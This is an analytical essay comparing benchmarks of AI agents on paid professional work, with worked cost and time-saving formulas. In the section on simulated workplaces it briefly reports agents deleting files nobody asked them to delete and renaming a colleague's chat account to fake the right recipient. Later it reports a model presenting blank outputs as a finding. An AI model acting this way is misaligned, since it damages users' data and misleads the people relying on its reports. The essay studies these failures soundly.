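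The Center chose generous conditions because a weak setup can make a model look less capable than it is. A freelancer has days to finish a project and can install any program it needs. If an agent fails after an hour without a suitable video editor, the result doesn't show whether it could have made the video with more time and the right software. This matters most to people who use RLI to prepare for automation, because an underestimate could leave them with less warning than they need. Expensive conditions can also become common fairly quickly, as the price cut for Fable 5.2 suggests.

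Tests under ordinary conditions better show what happens when someone opens an AI product and types a request. Few users would set up a computer with 30 programs, rent a graphics processor and configure a critic for a $200 job. A $150 spending limit is three-quarters of that price. High scores can also depend on long waits. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, using measurements by Artificial Analysis, that Fable 5.2's leading result on a general index of AI ability averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That cost is 11 times what it took to run the agents of 2025 on an entire RLI project.

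Testers face the same choice with safety filters. When Fable 5's filters flagged a request made through its programming interface, the model refused to answer, and testers could either count a failure or pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes "pure" tests, which try to measure Fable 5 alone, from "practical" ones, which include refusals and substitutions. Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 was substituted on about 8% of the tasks in its index. The figure is probably lower on RLI, because Anthropic's filters for its Fable models mainly cover cybersecurity and biology.

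Ordinary products and researchers' own setups are becoming more alike. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a product that plans a large job, divides it among several copies of the model and can check the results against the plan. Users now get some of what researchers once had to build. An ordinary product had already done better than researchers' setups in RLI's first round. Mazeika and colleagues ran Manus as its maker supplied it, and it came first, ahead of every model in their own scaffolds.

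An ordinary user can also give feedback that even the generous setup lacks. If the prongs on a ring look crude, the user can point them out and ask for another version, whereas RLI's agents have only an AI critic that may not notice.

The conditions matter less for the gap between GDPval and RLI scores than for the rise in RLI scores over time. GPT-5.5 had a day, a full desktop and a critic, and its RLI score was still almost 80 points below its GDPval score.

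## Simulated workplaces and other tests of paid work

GDPval and RLI differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Other evaluations combine the same features differently. Some use small jobs from a freelance marketplace, some use long projects that produce ordinary office files, and several count a task as complete only if every detail is right. Comparing one model's scores on several of these tests gives a better idea of which features matter.

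The evaluations can be roughly ordered by how much of the work is invented. RLI uses jobs that clients commissioned and paid for. GDPval comes next, with tasks that experts wrote to resemble their own work. In simulated workplaces, researchers invent the company, its files and sometimes its staff.

### Jobs that clients paid for

SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's February 2025 test of freelance programming, can give a model's result as a sum of money as well as a percentage, because each task is valued at what the client paid for it. Automated tests score most of the tasks by running the model's code and checking what it does. This suits software because a client who wants a broken payment button fixed mainly cares that it works, which a program can check by pressing it.

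*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers more trades, using 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for on Upwork. The researchers, who work at Upwork, deliberately chose simple, well-defined, fixed-price jobs. Experienced freelancers then wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, such as a required word count, and graded the AI's work on each one. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion that the freelancers labelled critical or important.

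Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of UpBench's jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.9% and GPT-5 19.6%. GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of RLI's projects, so some freelance work is easier for AI than the projects in RLI. UpBench's jobs are simpler, and its eight categories leave out graphic design and video.

UpBench's criteria also exclude matters of taste. Yi and colleagues told the freelancers to avoid words such as "professional" and "high-quality", because two graders might interpret them differently. UpBench therefore barely measures poor quality, the most common fault on RLI. On the other hand, UpBench's agents had very few tools and no web access, which probably lowered their scores.

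When an agent failed a job, it could try again with the grader's comments. These retries raised Claude's completion rate to 51.2% and GPT-5's to 33.5%. The published rates imply that Claude retried about 159 of its 194 failed jobs and completed 37 on the retry. Yi and colleagues did not test a second attempt without comments, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the comments.

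### An invented company

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software start-up on a server. The company has a code repository, shared office files, a project tracker and a chat system, all of which the researchers can reset to the same state before each attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays the staff, who each have a name, a role and a list of responsibilities, and an agent can message them for information.

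The 175 tasks include programming, project management, personnel, finance and administration. The researchers used the O*NET database to choose the kinds of work, then wrote the tasks from their own experience and brainstorming with language models. The work took 20 people about 3,000 hours, or about 17 per task.

The agent earns points at several checkpoints in each task. If the task is to launch a server, for example, a program checks whether the agent has copied the code, built the software and started the server. Claude grades results that a simple program cannot check.

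The best agent on the older version of the scaffold completed 24.0% of the tasks. In the revised paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most, at 30.3%. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results from July, gives a top score of 0.57 for "enterprise workflows", the group of benchmarks that includes TheAgentCompany. This was the lowest top score of any group, but it covers the whole group and is not a completion rate for TheAgentCompany alone.

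Agents did better at programming than at administration or finance, although people usually need more training to program. On UpBench, Claude Sonnet 4 similarly completed 68% of web and software jobs but only 21% of administrative ones, which are mostly data entry and transcription. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers concentrate on coding, and that examples of office work are scarce because companies keep them private.

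Some of the failures could not have happened on GDPval or RLI, because neither includes simulated colleagues. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent ended the task without contacting her. Another agent could not find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed a different user to match.

### Projects that experts acted out

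To simulate office life for *APEX-Agents* (2026), Vidgen, Mann and colleagues had bankers, consultants and lawyers act out client projects, each lasting 5 to 10 days. One expert played the client, while others played partners and junior staff. They exchanged emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides. The researchers work at Mercor, which recruits professionals to create tests and training data for AI.

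Each project produced a "world" with email, chat, a calendar and an average of 166 files. There are 33 worlds and 480 tasks. An agent can read the colleagues' old messages but cannot ask anyone a question.

The tasks are fairly short. Experts who had not written them averaged 1.37 hours per task on a sample of 96. About 88% of the tasks need only a written reply. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio using a share price from a valuation model and earnings from a particular set of accounts. The arithmetic is easy, but the agent has to find the right two numbers.

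An AI judge checks each answer against up to 10 criteria, and the agent passes only if its answer meets all of them. The judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of individual criteria, which are mostly factual.

When APEX-Agents was released, Gemini 3 Flash had the best result, 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. GPT-5.2 had scored 70.9% on GDPval a month earlier, although GDPval's tasks take people about five times as long. The low scores on APEX-Agents therefore cannot be due to task length.

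One reason may be that the experts tested their tasks on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro while writing them, and could make the tasks harder in response. Those three models all scored about 18%. The experts did not use either of the two leading models, and Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that the experts' choices lowered some models' scores more than others, but the models also differ in other ways.

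The agents were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% in all eight.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* reports a pass rate of 43.5% for Claude Opus 5. In separate runs by Artificial Analysis, Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1%. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, but Mercor publishes both pass rates and average shares of criteria met, so this figure may not be comparable with the others.

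Mercor has also released a new version with 240 tasks. Mercor (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the most consistent model on it, passing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. Other models sometimes made sense of a confusing set of messages on one attempt but did not look for the information on another.

### What simulation adds and loses

A simulation lets researchers check what an agent did as well as what it delivered. In TheAgentCompany, a program can search the chat records to see whether the agent contacted the finance director. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents had deleted files in 36 of 30,720 attempts, although no task called for it. On RLI, a similar mistake might go unnoticed because evaluators see only the finished work.

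Researchers can also repeat a simulation under the same conditions years later. This is harder when agents use the live web. Brand and Burnham found two public GDPval tasks that relied on web pages that no longer worked. They also estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened. APEX-Agents avoids both problems by turning off web search and keeping everything the agent needs in the files.

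TheAgentCompany's simulated tasks had no paying client, so they have no market price, and the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as good work. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks may differ from those in real companies. They also had to choose fairly straightforward tasks so that programs could check the results, which ruled out work such as thinking up a new product.

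Simulated workplaces are probably tidier than real ones. A simulated finance director, for example, is always available. Vidgen and colleagues' worlds include duplicate files and unrelated projects, but Brand and Burnham could not tell how closely this resembles a real office's mess. RLI's paid projects are also tidy because Mazeika and colleagues cleaned them up.

### Finished projects that a program can check

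Several evaluations from 2026 are designed to combine long, realistic work with repeatable checks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam from projects that experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. Its 1,490 tasks come from 55 fields, including engineering, medicine and film effects. An agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, and in most cases a program compares the agent's files with a reference that the agent cannot see.

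This method only works if the result can be checked. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because there are too many good answers, but they would accept a request to rebuild a particular game, because a program can play both versions and compare what happens. Agents' Last Exam can therefore include difficult visual work, but it leaves out much of the creative freedom that RLI allows a designer.

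Many tasks also have a condition that the agent must meet to score anything. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool crash into the part, no matter how accurate the rest of the work is.

In June, agents completed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. That average is so low partly because Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, and the hardest group has 38 tasks that most agents could not complete at all. Across all three groups, the best system, GPT-5.5 in Codex, completed 24.0% of the tasks.

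The newer public version has 122 tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 56 tasks completed (45.9%), while Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 53. These scores cover the whole public set, so it is better to compare them with the 24.0% than with the result below 1%. But the tasks have changed since June, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

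Sun and colleagues also compared scaffolds, and found that the choice of model affected scores about three times as much as the choice of scaffold. This supports the view that the agents' tools explain only part of the differences between scores. But a scaffold can still matter a lot for a single model, as with Claude Opus 4.7, which completed 20.4% of the tasks in Cursor and 13.2% in Claude Code.

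In about three-quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code, the agent misunderstood the task or chose the wrong approach, so better tools would not have fixed them. It often wrote its own script when an expert would have used specialised software.

### Two verdicts on the same work

Agents' Last Exam reports two results for each set of attempts. The pass rate counts only tasks with full marks, while the average score gives partial credit. The June results show how much the choice matters:

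| System | Easiest group: pass rate | Easiest group: average score | Hardest group: pass rate | Hardest group: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% | 64.7% | 0% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% | 67.4% | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% | 63.4% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 20.9% | 54.3% | 0% | 10.0% |

On the easiest tasks, GPT-5.5 completed more in Codex but earned more partial credit in ALE-Claw, the researchers' own scaffold. Which system did better depends on the measure, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Partial credit can be useful for comparing systems that complete no tasks. In the hardest group, Fable 5 and Opus 4.7 both completed none, but Opus 4.7 earned about twice as much partial credit.

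Together, the two results also show how close the models came to completing the tasks they failed. If a completed task scores 100%, GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged about 43% on the easiest tasks it failed. For Gemini 4 Carbon on the newer version, the figure is about 58%. Many of Gemini's failures therefore contain a good deal of correct work, but a client might still have to redo it.

TheAgentCompany combines both kinds of credit in one score:

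score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *C*

*C* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns six of eight points scores 37.5%, while one that earns all eight scores 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. It therefore earned only about 26% of the points on the tasks it did not complete, so most of those failures were not close.

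Partial credit is more useful when a person will finish the AI's work, and the pass rate when the work goes straight to a client. Neither measure shows how serious a mistake is, since a report with a wrong total and a report with a misspelled heading may both fail by a single point.

### Short requests with hidden problems

DAYJOB tests whether an agent can recognise such a serious mistake. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, describe 130 tasks by professionals in healthcare and finance. The data company Surge AI, where the researchers work, published the benchmark. Its requests are much shorter than GDPval's, but they come with far more files:

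| | DAYJOB healthcare | DAYJOB finance | GDPval gold subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of request | 49 words | 81 words | 337 words |
| Average number of input files | 19.8 | 25.7 | 1.2 |
| Average time for a person | 13.6 hours | 16.6 hours | 6.7 hours |

In one task, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund and asks if there is any reason not to send them. The files show that somebody entered a share price in South African rand when it was in cents, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing problems but missed this one.

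In another, a clinician asks for a quick look at some test results before sending a patient home with Bell's palsy, a form of facial weakness. The records also mention neck pain and slurred speech, which could be signs of a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol identified a possible blood vessel problem but still approved the discharge, and wrote that it shouldn't question the diagnosis "unless necessary".

Both tasks include the information the agent needs, but the person making the request has not noticed the problem, so the agent has to notice it. DAYJOB's low scores fit the finding that GPT-5 did worse on GDPval with shorter briefs, but DAYJOB's tasks are also longer and have a stricter pass mark.

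An agent has to meet every criterion to pass, and a typical task has around 50. An AI judge opens the files and checks each criterion separately. Claude Opus 5.5 has the best result in both fields, but its score depends heavily on how many mistakes the scoring rule allows:

| Criteria the agent must meet | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| All but one | 37.8% | 32.9% |
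| At least 90% | 62.4% | 58.3% |

The same work can therefore score about 24% or about 60%. The stricter score may seem unfair if the agent missed only a minor detail, but the looser one can hide a dangerous error. Finley and colleagues do not weight the criteria by importance, so an agent could meet 95% of them and still give the wrong advice on whether to send the fund's reports.

Surge AI has since added 50 tax assignments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads its *DAYJOB* leaderboard on these with a pass rate of 10.8%, even though passing requires meeting only 95% of the criteria. Tax work may be harder for these models, or the tasks may contain more traps.

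### Projects that change along the way

Most of these evaluations give an agent everything at the start. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses material from 11 real projects to test what happens when the work changes. The projects include a financial investigation, an interior design and a set of legal contracts, and contain 150 smaller tasks in total. Almost two-thirds of the input files arrive after a project has begun, and simulated clients comment on the agent's work.

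The agent also has to build on its own earlier files, so an unfixed mistake in the second task can carry over into the tenth.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score for final deliveries, 65.0 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 63.7. Claude scored at least 90 on half of the smaller tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 36%. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final delivery than on the tasks along the way.

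A common problem was that an agent recorded a change but did not apply it everywhere. In one financial project, the client corrected a payment from 48.4 million to 42.5 million yuan. The agent wrote the new amount in a note but left the old one in the table that fed its calculations. In the interior design project, another agent noted that the client no longer wanted a dressing table, but its list of current decisions still included it.

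Agents could sometimes repair their earlier work. In one project, Claude failed to hand in a workbook of bank transactions and scored zero for that task. It noticed the missing file during the next task, rebuilt it with 3,327 transactions and finished the project with 84.1, the highest score of any system.

The final delivery has extra criteria, so the drop in scores at the end does not prove that the work got worse. Contradictions between files explain only part of the drop. The systems generally scored lower on the quality of individual final files than on whether the files agreed with each other, and files that agree can still repeat the same wrong number.

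### Which designs go with low scores

GPT-5 took four of these tests, which makes it possible to compare the designs without changing the model:

| Evaluation | Source of the work | Average time for a person | What counts as success | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by experts | 6.7 hours | An expert prefers the AI's work or calls a tie | 38.8% |
| UpBench | Paid freelance jobs | – | Every critical or important criterion | 19.6% |
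| APEX-Agents | Simulated projects | 1.4 hours | Every criterion | 18.3% |
| RLI | Mostly paid freelance projects | 28.9 hours | As good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client | 1.7% |

Neither the source of the work nor the length of the tasks predicts the score well. GPT-5 did about equally well on UpBench, which is close to real paid work, and on APEX-Agents, which is mostly simulated. APEX-Agents also has the shortest tasks but the second-lowest score.

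Requiring every important detail to be right is associated with lower scores on UpBench and APEX-Agents. That requirement cannot explain the much lower score on RLI, where evaluators overlook small faults if the freelancer's work has similar ones. The clearest difference between RLI and the other three tests is that more of its work requires the agent to see or hear. This supports the view that images, sound and 3D models caused much of the gap in 2025, although GPT-5 also had different tools on each test.

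Newer models show that office work can be just as difficult under a strict enough rule:

| Evaluation | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| RLI | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| DAYJOB healthcare | 24.7% | 11.6% |
| DAYJOB finance | 23.9% | 21.5% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 43.4% | 42.6% |

DAYJOB has no animations or 3D models, but Opus 5.5 scores almost as low on it as on RLI. The tasks require agents to search many files, question what a colleague has told them and get every detail right. The results at the 90% pass mark suggest that requiring every detail to be right has a large effect on scores.

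People might also find these rules hard to satisfy. A professional who met each of 50 independent criteria 98% of the time would meet all of them on only about 36% of tasks. So a score of 24% on DAYJOB could be far below a professional's score or fairly close to it, and the only way to find out is to give professionals the same tasks.

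## From a score to time and money saved

An agent that does 39% of its tasks as well as a professional can save or waste time, depending on how long it takes to check its work and redo the other 61%.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculated GPT-5's 90-fold speed advantage on GDPval by dividing the expert's 404 minutes by the model's four and a half. In September 2025, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* reported that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures cover only the model's running time and fees.

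### Trying the model once

A more realistic comparison includes the expert who has to use the result. The expert gives the task to the model, checks what comes back and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job by hand. The expected time is:

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

*M* is the model's time, *R* is the time to review its work, *w* is the share of its work that passes and *H* is the time the expert needs to do the task alone. On GDPval, the review takes 109 minutes on average. For GPT-5, with a pass rate of 39%, the formula gives:

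4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert saves 44 minutes out of 404, which is a speed-up of 1.12. In money, the average task costs $307 instead of $361.

The 109 minutes is the average time graders took the first time they judged a given task. It probably overstates the review time for an expert who already knows the task, since a grader first has to read the brief and the input files. But a grader only has to decide which deliverable is better, while someone who will put their name on a report may want to check every figure in it.

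Patwardhan and colleagues define *w* as the share of comparisons in which the AI's deliverable is rated better. But the 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is close to its win-or-tie rate, and its rate for wins alone was 35.5%. Using 35.5%, the speed-up would be only 1.08.

### The break-even rate

Trying the model saves time if the expected time is less than *H*. Subtracting *H* from both sides and rearranging gives the condition:

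*w* > (*M* + *R*) / *H*

For GPT-5, the right-hand side is 113.5 / 404, so the break-even pass rate is about 28%. If a model passes less often than that, checking its work takes the expert more time than the model saves. Measured in money, the break-even rate is 24%. The share of time saved is the pass rate minus the break-even rate for time, which for GPT-5 is 39% − 28% = 11%.

The published results for the four OpenAI models fit this:

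| Model | Pass rate | Speed-up without checking | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is well below the break-even rate, and an expert who tried it first would spend about an hour longer on each task. o4-mini is barely above the rate and saves almost nothing. The column that leaves out checking ranks the models in the opposite order, because GPT-4o did the worst work but did it fastest.

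In the last column, the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one passes. The expected time is (*M* + *R*) / *w*, so the break-even rate is the same, but gains and losses are both larger. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 fails some tasks every time, as it probably does, the expert would review bad attempts at them forever. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the formula can also overstate the time, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at checking.

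Review time also limits the speed-up from better models. A model with GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, GPT-5's running time and the same 109 minutes of review would give a speed-up of about 2.3 from one try. Even a model whose work always passed would reach only 3.6. A larger speed-up requires faster reviews, or enough trust in the model to skip some of them.

### The same formula on RLI

An RLI project takes a person 28.9 hours on average. If checking took 27% of that time, as it did on GDPval, it would take 7.8 hours per project, but RLI's evaluators took 11.4 minutes. The table gives the expected hours per project for each review time, leaving out the agent's running time because nobody has to watch it run.

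| Review time | Break-even rate | Agent that passes 2.5% | Agent that passes 41.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 hours | 27% | 36.0 hours (7.1 lost) | 24.8 hours (4.1 saved) |
| 11.4 minutes | 0.7% | 28.4 hours (0.5 saved) | 17.2 hours (11.7 saved) |

The agents of October 2025 would have been a serious waste of time with the longer review, but even Manus, which scored 2.5%, was marginally worth trying with the shorter one.

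The shorter time is more realistic for the 2025 agents, because a client doesn't need 7.8 hours to reject a video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes. With an agent like Manus, a client could spend up to 43 minutes checking each project (2.5% of 28.9 hours) before the attempt stopped being worthwhile.

Eleven minutes is much less plausible for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%. More of its failures probably look like good work at first, and a client who wants to use the files has to check them properly. RLI's evaluators could also compare the work with the freelancer's finished version, which a real client would not have. For the apartment project, the client would have to check the floor plan's dimensions against the site measurements, then open the 3D models to see whether they match the pictures.

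Work that passes may take far longer to review than work that fails. If a client took 11.4 minutes to reject a bad deliverable and 7.8 hours to review a good one, reviews would average 3.3 hours for an agent whose work passes 41.3% of the time, and the client would save 8.6 hours per project. Near misses would reduce that saving, because the client might spend hours on one before finding the fault.

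Hong and colleagues found an example of each kind of failure in their tests at Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.1, given many samples of Epoch's style, designed a graph so crammed with information that it communicated little. A designer can see that at a glance. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and presented blank answers as a finding. That work is much harder to reject, because someone has to check the individual runs to learn that the output limit caused the blanks.

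### What the formula leaves out

The expert in the formula discards every failed deliverable and starts again, but a report with two wrong tables still has a usable structure. If repairing a failure took half as long as doing the task from scratch, GPT-5's speed-up on GDPval would rise from 1.12 to 1.7. Even a model that never passed would save time if repairs took less than about 72% of the original time. In Hong's results, for example, no model met Epoch's standard for employees. Work like this can still help, but a person has to find and fix each mistake, and the faulty pilot experiment would probably have to be rerun.

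GDPval's pass mark is also stricter than many employers need. The formula assumes the expert redoes usable work if it is weaker than a professional's. By the most generous estimate, 82% of GPT-5's deliverables were usable. If the expert accepted all of those, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times.

Catastrophic mistakes, by contrast, reduce the savings. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of these mistakes, which can be disproportionately high in some fields. About 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophically bad, and the formula assumes that the reviewer catches them all. Suppose the reviewer misses one in ten, so that one task in 500 does damage. GPT-5 saves $54 per task, or $27,000 over 500 tasks, so a single mistake costing more than that would wipe out the savings. The formula also leaves out the expensive mistakes that professionals make.

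It also leaves out any review of the professional's own work, although a supervisor would often check it. If that check also took 109 minutes, a task without AI would take 513 minutes. The expected time with GPT-5 would be 426 minutes, for a speed-up of 1.20, and the break-even rate would fall to 22%.

Finally, a sensible user would use the model only for tasks it is likely to pass. Suppose GPT-5 passed 70% of one half of the tasks and 8% of the other half, which averages 39%. Using it for every task would save 11% of the time, as before, but using it only for the first half would save 21%. Epoch has found one such task, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped it from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate it in their daily work.

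A user can only choose this way after learning which tasks the model does well, which takes some failed attempts. Somebody also has to write the brief. Brand and Burnham describe the tasks in both GDPval and RLI as well defined and relatively self-contained, so these calculations don't include the time it takes to get a job into that state.

### Dollars earned

RLI has two measures of its own that turn passes into money. The first, *dollars earned*, adds up what the human versions of an agent's completed projects cost. No client paid the agents anything. Mazeika and colleagues report these totals for the first round, out of a possible $143,991:

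| Agent | Projects completed | Dollars earned | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 | $287 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 | $256 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 | $172 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 | $105 |

Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money. The six projects it completed paid $287 on average, above RLI's median price of $200, so the low earnings don't show that it could do only the cheap jobs. A few very large projects raise the mean price far above both figures, and six projects picked at random would usually include none of them. An agent that completed only the $22,500 project would have earned 13 times as much as Manus.

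The prices date from when the freelancers did the work, mostly within the past five years, and Mazeika and colleagues did not adjust them for inflation. The same projects would probably cost more today.

### Autoflation

The second measure, *autoflation*, treats the 240 projects as a basket of goods, like the one statisticians use to track consumer prices. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole basket falls when a buyer gets each project in the cheapest way that works:

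autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest costs) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose a basket has three projects, for which freelancers charge $100, $200 and $700. If an agent completes the $200 project for $5 and fails the other two, the basket costs $805 instead of $1,000, and autoflation is 19.5%. The agent's cost for a project it fails is treated as infinite, so the buyer pays the freelancer's price.

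Several agents can contribute to autoflation, because the buyer may use a different one for each project. Mazeika and colleagues describe autoflation in the first round as close to its minimum. The dollar totals imply a value between about 1% and 4%. It would be about 1% if the other agents completed only projects that Manus also completed, and 4% if no two agents completed the same project.

The measure favors AI because it assumes the buyer knows in advance which agent will succeed. A real buyer would also pay for the failures. At the 2025 average of $2.34 per attempt, running one agent on all 240 projects would cost about $560, a third of the $1,720 Manus earned. Checking each result once, at 11.4 minutes per project, would take almost 46 hours. At the roughly $24 an hour that RLI's freelancers earned, the checks would cost another $1,100, leaving the buyer about $60 of the $1,720.

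Later agents complete more projects but can cost far more to run. When the Center for AI Safety tested Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it allowed up to $150 per project. If every project had used the full $150, each of the model's 38 successes would have cost about $950, more than the average price of a project. The real cost was lower because the Center set the limit high enough for most projects to finish without reaching it.

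Scale Labs lists a slightly different measure, *cost savings*, which averages the percentage saved on each project and counts a failure as 0%. In the three-project example it would be 32.5%, because the $200 project counts as much as the $700 one. An agent's cost savings cannot exceed its automation rate.

Neither the Center's July results nor Scale Labs' leaderboard updates any of these measures, so the dollar value of the recent rise is uncertain. Fable 5.2's 99 completed projects would be worth about $28,000, or 20% of the total, if they averaged $287 each like Manus's, and about $59,000, or 41%, if their average matched the whole set's. The $22,500 project alone could change that share by almost 16 percentage points.

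## What the results say about overstated benchmarks and slow adoption

People who think organisations are slow to use AI can cite GDPval, and people who think benchmarks overstate AI's abilities can cite RLI. Both arguments rely on assumptions that the test scores don't support.

### The argument from GDPval

The argument for slow adoption goes like this:

1. AI matches experts on GDPval's tasks.
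2. GDPval's tasks represent paid work.
3. AI's economic effects are small.
4. Therefore, organisations must be slow to adopt AI.

Patwardhan and colleagues come close to this argument in their case for testing ability directly. They think a direct test gives earlier warning than adoption rates or GDP growth and is easier to interpret. If an accounting firm's output rises by 3%, the cause could be AI, a new manager or a good year for the firm's clients. A test in which accountants choose between a model's spreadsheets and a colleague's measures the model's work directly.

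GDPval is more useful as an early warning if people know how early it is. If a technology can take decades to spread, as electricity did, even a long absence of economic effects is weak evidence that AI can't already do the work. Anyone who argues from GDPval should therefore say how long they expect the delay to be, because otherwise no result could count against them.

The claim that AI matches experts was about half true in autumn 2025, when the best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with them. The claim was much stronger by April 2026, when GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%. Organisations could not have been slow to adopt this ability before models had it. An expert who tried GPT-4o first would have lost about an hour per GDPval task, so slow adoption isn't needed to explain why that model changed little in 2024.

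GDPval's tasks resemble paid work, and experts rated them as typical of their occupations, but doing a professional's job takes more than matching the professional on self-contained tasks. Brand and Burnham point out that the tasks are separate from a company's policies, processes and strategy, which its staff have to keep in mind. For instance, the golf club's concierge might delay the new booking procedure for a week, knowing that the manager is about to change the cancellation rules.

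This limits how large the economic effects could be even if everybody adopted AI at once. Suppose the concierge spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week on documents like the one in GDPval and the rest with members. GPT-5 saves about 11% of the time on such tasks after accounting for the time spent checking and redoing its work, so the concierge would gain 1.1 hours, or less than 3% of the week. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate, the saving would be about 57% of those 10 hours, or 14% of the week. Small effects in 2025 are therefore unsurprising, but if the effects of 2026 models are also small, slow adoption will be a more plausible explanation.

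Surveys broadly support the premise that the effects so far are small. A poll of 1,250 employed US adults, described in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), puts job losses at about 3% of workers. More people reported gains between 2023 and 2026, with 6% moving into roles that AI had created and 9% receiving promotions linked to AI. The 3% may be too low, because a poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another.

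Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 US adults in summer 2026. They found that 55% of workers did not use AI for work even once a month. A third of workers used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% of workers who reported saving at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of the hours saved. If nobody lost time by using AI, the average worker saved at least 57 minutes a week (24% × 1 hour + 9% × 8 hours), or about 2.4% of a 40-hour week.

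The 55% could be evidence of slow adoption. If the heaviest users save a whole working day every week, many of their colleagues could presumably save something too. But the heaviest users may have the most suitable work, since the savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority. Workers who avoid AI because it doesn't help them are not slow to adopt it. Some of the 55% probably do physical work, and others may have tried AI and found that checking its output took too long.

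AI could also be capable and widely used without eliminating many jobs. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 US occupations, gives several reasons. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may need somebody to hold accountable, and lower costs may increase demand. If the bakery's price list cost a quarter as much, the owner might order one every season and spend the same in total. This explains small effects on employment better than small effects on productivity, because the bakery would get four price lists instead of one.

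Mazeika and colleagues give a reason to doubt that workers could always move on to new kinds of work. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do their next jobs. AI models have more general skills, so an AI that could do all of today's remote work could probably learn many of the jobs that replaced it.

### The argument from RLI

The opposing argument starts from low scores:

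1. AI fails nearly all complete freelance projects.
2. Therefore, benchmarks on which AI does well overstate what it can do in real work.
3. An AI that cannot do the work has little effect on the economy.
4. Therefore, AI's small effects need no further explanation.

In October 2025, AI agents failed nearly all the projects in RLI. Mazeika and colleagues went further and wrote that most economically valuable remote work was far beyond the agents' abilities. RLI cannot establish that, because the researchers left out content writing and similar jobs on the grounds that AI could already do many of them.

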